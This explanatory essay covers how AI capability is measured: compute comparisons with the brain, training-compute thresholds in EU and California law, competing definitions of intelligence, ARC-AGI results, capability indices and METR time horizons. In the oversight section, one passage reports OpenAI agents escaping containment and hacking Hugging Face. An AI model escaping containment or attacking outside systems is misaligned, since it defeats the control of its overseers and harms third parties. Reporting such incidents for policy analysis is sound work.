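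A single H100 has about as much computing power as Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain. An H100 bought in 2022 is no faster today, but it can run far better models because developers have found better ways to train them. If intelligence came from matching the brain's speed, the chip's abilities would not have changed.

These estimates also describe the computing power needed to run a mind, not to produce one. A person lives through about 10^9 seconds by the age of thirty, so a brain running at Carlsmith's estimated speed would have performed about 10^24 operations by then. Google passed that total in 2022 when it used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. PaLM could explain jokes, but it could not do the work of an ordinary thirty-year-old office employee. After four more years of research, models can do much more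 of that work, but training compute also grew enormously over the same period, so neither research nor compute alone explains the change.

Brain-equivalent hardware is also not a firm minimum. Moravec put a person's general-purpose calculating ability at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. Computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power. Depending on the method, a program may need far more operations than the brain for one task and far fewer for another. The comparison is still useful as a rough check on whether hardware is obviously too weak, as it was for most of the twentieth century, but it adds little now that cheap machines are within the range.

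### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

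California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

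Training compute has practical advantages as a regulatory threshold. A company can calculate it before finishing a model, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. For any given method, more training compute also usually produces a more capable model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out laws like California's SB 53, explains that SB 53 aims to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Covering the leading companies may be enough for that purpose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

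Kaplan's disclosure shows that the threshold can be a poor proxy for capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 appear to fall below California's threshold, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic can still have duties under the law if it has trained any model above the threshold, but the definition misses some of the models that made news for their abilities. Many of these models probably still exceed the lower European threshold. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less training compute, so increasingly capable models fall below any fixed threshold.

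The 10^26 FLOP threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI found that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data above the threshold, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Judging by Kaplan's figures, the count may grow more slowly, but a model that barely passes the threshold in 2030 will probably be far less capable than the best models of that year.

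Training compute also doesn't measure how people use a model. The total is the same whether a model answers at once or reasons for an hour, and whether a company runs one copy or a million. A small model can learn from a much larger one and still fall below the threshold, although European regulators count the computing power a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. The AI Act partly addresses these gaps by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that it does not pose such a risk.

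Some failures of oversight do not depend on where the compute threshold is set. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold depends on the kind of harm, so a lower compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended a broader approach, with baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and use, and power to cap AI that designs its own successors.

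The stakes are higher for international proposals, many of which would control dangerous AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for these plans, since a group with too few chips to be monitored might be able to train a frontier model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need about 10^26 to match it. Both the 3 × 10^26 figure and the efficiency gain are guesses. At 40% efficiency, 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 290 days, or all of Colossus 2 for just under two days.

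## Choosing a definition of intelligence and a test for it

An assessor has to define intelligence before measuring it, because the result can depend on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that existing AI systems are already artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human competence, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On the same evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held if AGI means performing well on tasks, but failed if it means having a human-like profile of mental abilities or learning new skills as efficiently as people do. If AGI means replacing human labour, the claim could not be judged without data on jobs.

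*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions. One is the ability to solve hard problems, which Deep Blue had. Another is getting better over time, which Deep Blue could not do unless its engineers changed it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares definitions using four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition is close to ordinary usage, exact, simple, and useful for finding general scientific laws. Carnap thought such a definition could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false. For example, people once called whales fish, but zoologists excluded them because a narrower category was more useful for their work.

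### Reaching goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that makes observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game, a maze or a job. It also returns a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter combine these rewards in one formula:

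Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^−10, or about one in a thousand, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

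The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligent person would still expect 10.

Deep Blue has a very low Υ. It would collect nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is one environment among infinitely many and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple program that keeps a table of what it has observed and done, and usually repeats whichever actions have earned the most reward. This program would play terrible chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

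Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, so nobody knows its value for any current model or for a human being. Finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that produces the environment. Running all the shorter programs to rule them out doesn't work because, as with AIXI, there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops such an approximation for use on real programs.

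The main objection is to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simplicity also depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer whose programs Legg and Hutter measure. If the reference machine had the rules of chess built in, chess would need only a few bits, and Deep Blue would rank higher. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

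Υ also does not account for how much computing power the agent uses. Legg and Hutter disagree with Kurzweil's definition of intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. By their definition, a model becomes more intelligent if it earns more reward because its owner bought more chips.

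### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is its practice. With unlimited priors or experience, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but useless at a new one. Chollet therefore treats skill as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.

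He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. Puzzles in the second version, from March 2025, combine several rules, and people need about 300 seconds for each one instead of 30. The third version consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The foundation that runs the tests explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the player gets no instructions and has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels.

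ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the AI needs a larger number, a, the AI earns (h/a)² of the credit. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. The score does not count thinking, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing points.

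When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026). Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model and month of its score in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
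| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the second.

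Its best run, at a slightly lower setting, scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. The organisers' test set has 55 games, according to *Schema* (2026), so the run cost about $340 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it. More reasoning sometimes cost less. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off and 62.7% for $26,098 with maximum reasoning, presumably because it wasted fewer moves.

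On ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025, higher scores cost more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 a puzzle. ARC Prize lists the best commercial model at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle, and a system built on top of another model at 54% for $30. Each step up added about 15 points and cost more than ten times as much, although these were three different systems.

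A high ARC score is good evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense only if the puzzles are new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The paper argues that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The third version keeps 110 of its 135 games unpublished, but developers can still train on games like the 25 public ones. The test counts a model's experience within each game but not its enormous experience from training.

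Critics also question what the action count measures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the scores depend more on perception than on planning, although the designers meant to test reasoning. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts the comparison with people as useful evidence but argues that a model could match human efficiency without forming the same ideas or revising them the same way. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that learning skills efficiently is all that people mean by intelligence.

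The 2026 results surprised the test's designers, who had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

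### Matching an educated adult

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for more than a century, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts their methods to machines. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides mental ability into ten areas, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which abilities correlate in people. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

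| Area | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
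| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The published scores stop at GPT-5, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the 2025 table. An assessor who wants a current figure would have to test the models. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by specifying the kinds of task and letting examiners use the best tests available, so developers cannot simply train on a fixed list of questions.

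Legg and Hutter had objected to this approach in 2007. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test can reveal a lot about a person. That may not be true of a computer. Programmers could combine separate programs for number sequences, shape puzzles and word analogies and get a respectable IQ score from a machine that could do almost nothing else. Testing ten broad areas makes this harder, but it still assumes that doing well on the tests indicates ability at other tasks.

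The total can also hide a serious gap. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in memory storage would score 90, yet it would forget within days everything a colleague had taught it. The scale stops at 100 points, the level of an educated adult, so it can't measure superintelligence. Faster chips could directly raise the speed score, but speed is only one of the ten areas.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

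All three approaches produce a number, and some critics think that is a mistake. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. He relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who pointed out that a true quantity can be ordered and added. For example, two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank. IQ scores can't be added like this because they show how far someone is from the average of a group, so a score of 140 doesn't mean that someone is twice as intelligent as a person who scores 70.

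Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Someone who treated the steps as equal would badly underestimate diamond's hardness. Brock thinks Altman makes the same mistake when he writes of "linearly increasing intelligence". He argues that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also made it when he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and then extended the line to AGI by 2027.

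Brock also rejects money as a unit for measuring intelligence. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Brock argues that a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates, and that a company could earn $100 billion from a product that nobody would call a mind.

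In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane argues that "intelligent" is a word of praise for how someone carries out a mental task, much as "moral" is for conduct. Some people reason poorly about mathematics but understand other people very well, and whether to call them intelligent depends on the context. He concludes that no single scale could rank people, animals and machines, and that Bostrom's superintelligence is therefore ill-defined. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a position between Crane's and that of Legg and Hutter. It accepts that general intelligence means achieving many goals in many environments, but argues that reducing this to one number requires arbitrary choices.

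People who worry about superintelligence often accept part of this criticism. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line, with a village idiot and Einstein close together and a chimpanzee far below them. Yet *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers no, though it maintains that there are still levels AI has not reached. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence with strength, which is also a loose bundle of related abilities, and points out that everyone still understands the claim that Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother.

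Brock's argument seriously weakens forecasts that extrapolate a trend in "intelligence" to a date, because the trend's shape depends on the scale. It weakens comparisons much less. Diamond scratches every other mineral on the Mohs scale, whatever numbers mineralogists assign to them. Similarly, a machine that far outperformed people in every domain of interest would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, even without a common unit. Crane's point still applies to the phrase "of interest", because choosing the domains is a value judgement.

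### Two systems with the same score

Suppose systems A and B each solve 80 of 100 puzzles, after A practised on a million similar puzzles and B on a hundred.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the ranking depends on whether measurement starts before or after practice. If it starts after, A and B score equally on these puzzles, and their performance in other environments determines which has the higher Υ. If it starts before, B scores much higher. For example, if neither system solves any puzzles during practice and each solves 80% afterwards, then over two million puzzles A solves 40% of the total and B almost 80%.

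Chollet would rank B higher if both systems started with the same knowledge, since B needed one ten-thousandth as much practice. But if B's programmers had built in the rules of the puzzles, its small number of examples would prove little. The psychometric approach seems at first to give both systems the same reasoning score. But Hendrycks and colleagues intend that score to cover new problems, and after a million examples these puzzles may no longer be new to A. Brock would accept that both solved 80 and that B needed less practice, but not that B has a larger amount of intelligence.

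Testing both systems on a new kind of puzzle helps to tell the explanations apart. Suppose the original puzzles involve rotating shapes, and the assessor then gives each system a hundred practice examples that combine rotation with counting. If A drops to 10 correct answers and B gets 70, A had probably learned only the original puzzles, while B had learned a way of solving puzzles. If both do well, A learned slowly but still learned something general. If both fail, B's quick start probably came from built-in knowledge of rotation.

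In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) calculated a small example in which two programs had to choose an action based on one relevant bit of information and ignore an irrelevant one. The first program learned the rule, and the second memorised the right action for all four combinations of the two bits. Both scored 100% in training. Across 1,000 new environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information, the rule learner scored 1.00 and the memoriser 0.54.

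Something similar may have happened with the ARC tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Different harnesses could explain much of that gap, since changing the harness alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0% at its low reasoning setting. An assessor would have to run both models with the same harness to find out how much of the gap it explains.

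### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of memorisation, a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length in a table. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could pass Alan Turing's test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation. But the people who filled in the table would have done all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

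The usual reply is that such a table could not exist. Suppose the judge types only 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each. The table would need 10^100 entries, but the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Each further word makes the table ten times larger, so better computer memory won't solve the problem. Any real machine that can hold a long, open conversation must therefore produce most of its replies from something far smaller than the table, and so must have captured some of the patterns in language and the world.

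Block could answer that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. As Legg and Hutter note, the argument then counts against every test based only on behaviour. They do not mind, because they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside if it performs well in a wide range of environments. That position is reasonable for judging what machines will be able to do, but poor for judging whether machines understand anything.

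The size of the table rules out memorisation only on open-ended tests. A table of answers to 100 known puzzles fits on any phone, and a model can learn the patterns in millions of practice puzzles. An assessor should therefore worry about memorisation whenever a test is fixed, public or easy to imitate. GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against simple memorisation, since the model described unfamiliar games in a compact shorthand of objects and rules and used that shorthand to plan moves.

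Storage and thinking also overlap in ordinary programs. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a neural network that learned from a chess engine's evaluations and can now play strongly without searching. The engine did the searching earlier, and the network reuses the results. Sunehag compares systems by what they can achieve with a given amount of computation and outside information, which he calls their "grasp". A system with little grasp can still succeed by using a lot of computation, which he calls "grind". Comparing systems this way requires deciding what counts as part of each system, because a hint from outside, a saved note or a table of solved endgames can all replace computation.

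### Matching the definition to the purpose

Legg and Hutter's definition is a good starting point for judging whether superintelligence is approaching. Like Bostrom's, it concerns results across many domains, and it does not stop at human level. Nobody can compute its formula, so an assessor has to substitute a broad set of real tasks, perhaps through a capability index, and choose the task weights and state them openly.

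Chollet's definition is better for judging whether AI can handle problems that nobody has prepared it for, as original research often requires. ARC-AGI-3 now provides good evidence that the best models can do this in small games, although it can't rule out help from similar games in training. But it is of little further use for tracking those models, because a model that scores 100% cannot score higher. The assessor needs unpublished tasks of a new kind, and should record how much practice each system had.

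An employer who wants to know what still prevents AI from doing a person's job would learn more from the psychometric profile, especially its lowest scores. The total score matters less, because skill at mathematics does not make up for an inability to remember instructions.

The sceptics' approach suits laws and contracts. A rule about models that can help build biological weapons can name that ability without mentioning intelligence. If a contract depends on a word like AGI, Aguilera Briones recommends checking who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict and who may revise it.

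To separate intelligence from computing power, an assessor also has to decide whether a measure should penalize the use of computation. Υ doesn't. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't either, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost. If a company doubles its chips and lets the same model think for longer, the model may collect more reward and win more games, but its grasp, in Sunehag's sense, stays the same.

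## Measuring what AI models can do

In July 2025 Epoch AI added a fourth, harder tier to FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, as the newsletter Latent Space reported on the day OpenAI launched the model.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Tier 4 took fourteen months to become saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so a better successor could hardly score higher on any of the three.

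A benchmark that is too hard also hides differences between models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would have scored zero on FrontierMath. A chart of Tier 4 scores going back to those models would stay flat for years, climb steeply, then flatten again, even if models had improved at a constant rate. Test designers also influence when the climb comes, because they have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass, and they often include very hard problems so that the test stays useful for longer.

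### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, got around this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that every score follows the same formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise with ability, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

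On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. If the slope were 1, they would score 40% and 66%.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 50% and model Y scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. That puts Y one unit above X. On a second benchmark with the same slope, Y scores 50% and model Z scores 73%, so Z is one unit above Y and two units above X.

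Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the actual scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula is used to estimate the missing scores.

The formula does not include dates or computing power. Even so, the ability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

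The ability and difficulty numbers have no meaning on their own, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues had to choose a scale, so they gave the benchmark WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's number is about 1.7 times GPT-4's on this scale, but it would be only 1.09 times as large if the zero point were ten units lower, so the ratio doesn't show that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as able as GPT-4.

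Some choices behind the index are also a matter of convenience. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding any new data. The 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The newest ones probably look harder than they are, because few models had done well on them, and scores near zero give little information about how capable a model must be before its scores start to rise.

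### What one number leaves out

The formula gives each model a single number for ability, so it cannot represent a model that is better at some things than its overall level suggests. Ho and colleagues looked for such models by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

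In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham found that two numbers explain most of the variation. The first is close to general ability. He called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

Which model ranks highest depends on which benchmarks are counted. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's current index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. When Epoch AI uses only mathematics benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scores 170. On software engineering alone, it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a firm that wants a model for programming would choose Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score.

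A single number is a reasonable summary of what a model can do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for about 81% of the variation between models. An assessor can use it to judge whether AI is improving in general, but should look at the separate scores before drawing conclusions about a particular kind of work.

### The current index

Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the same method with continually updated data. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The table lists some models that led the index when they were released. The scores up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, and the last one comes from Lee.

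| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 124–131 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | not given |

Among models without built-in reasoning, the top score rose by about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted this faster trend to models released up to June 2026. Extending the trend to late September gives 166, which matches GPT-6 Astra's score. Extending it to early December gives about 169, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175.

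At 14 points a year, one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. Claude Fable 5's interval is more than six points wide, so its position is uncertain by over five months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, scored less than a point below it, too small a gap to tell which of the two is more able. Old scores also change when new results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September 1 data and 162 after GPT-6 Astra was added.

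In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in the index, which ranks models by their benchmark results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both of them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. A model can lead the index and still fall short at ordinary office work.

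### Ability in hours of human work

An employer cannot tell from an index of 166 what a model can do. The evaluation group METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability.

METR times people with the right expertise as they do a set of tasks. A model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now uses more than a hundred software tasks and also gives an 80% horizon.

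The hours measure the length of the task, not how long the model runs. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes, or work on it for days and fail. It fails at half of such tasks, and many employers would want a higher success rate. Suppose each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at 12 hours and 4 to 1 at 3 hours, which is two doublings shorter, so the model's 80% horizon is 3 hours.

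Horizons have grown very quickly. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours and that her forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative.

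Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and its figures for how long the long ones take humans are more often guesses. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days. At that pace, it would take about fifteen months to get from the bottom of Cotra's interval to the top, which is more than twelve times higher.

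Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models outgrow the tasks. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. The older part of the trend seems more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, most results fell within their earlier intervals.

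As of October, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or their successors, so assessors had no good current figure in hours. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but it relied mainly on one exercise, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

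### One trend on four scales

Ho and colleagues compared their abilities with METR's horizons and found a close relation:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This conversion gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours. A year's progress adds 0.55 to C, which multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. (The paper's main text gives five months, but its footnote works out to four.) The conversion also widens the uncertainty, since growth in C of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year multiplies the horizon by 5 to 12.

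The current index gives nearly the same result. When Epoch AI launched it, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. But researchers chose both conversions to match METR's horizons, so the agreement adds little evidence beyond METR's doubling time of 129 days.

The table shows an imaginary series of models that starts at GPT-5's level and improves by exactly 0.55 units a year. The benchmark has a difficulty of 3.475 and a slope of 4.

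| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of Ho and colleagues | 2.65 | 3.20 | 3.75 | 4.30 |
| Time horizon in hours | 3 | 23 | 175 | 1,330 |
| Score on the benchmark | 4% | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| 1 divided by the share of wrong answers | 1.04 | 1.3 | 4 | 28 |

The models are the same in every row, but the first row shows steady growth and the second shows an explosion. The third looks like a breakthrough in the second year followed by a slowdown, and in the last row nearly all the progress comes at the end.

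The last row applies Hutter's rescaling, which converts a bounded intelligence I to 1/(1−I), to a test score. On this scale the intelligence of his imaginary chess program goes to infinity, which Hutter calls a mathematical singularity but probably not a real intelligence explosion. He also says such a scale might sometimes be more useful than the bounded one, because among agents that are all close to perfect, a tiny advantage could decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a fraction of a second decides a race.

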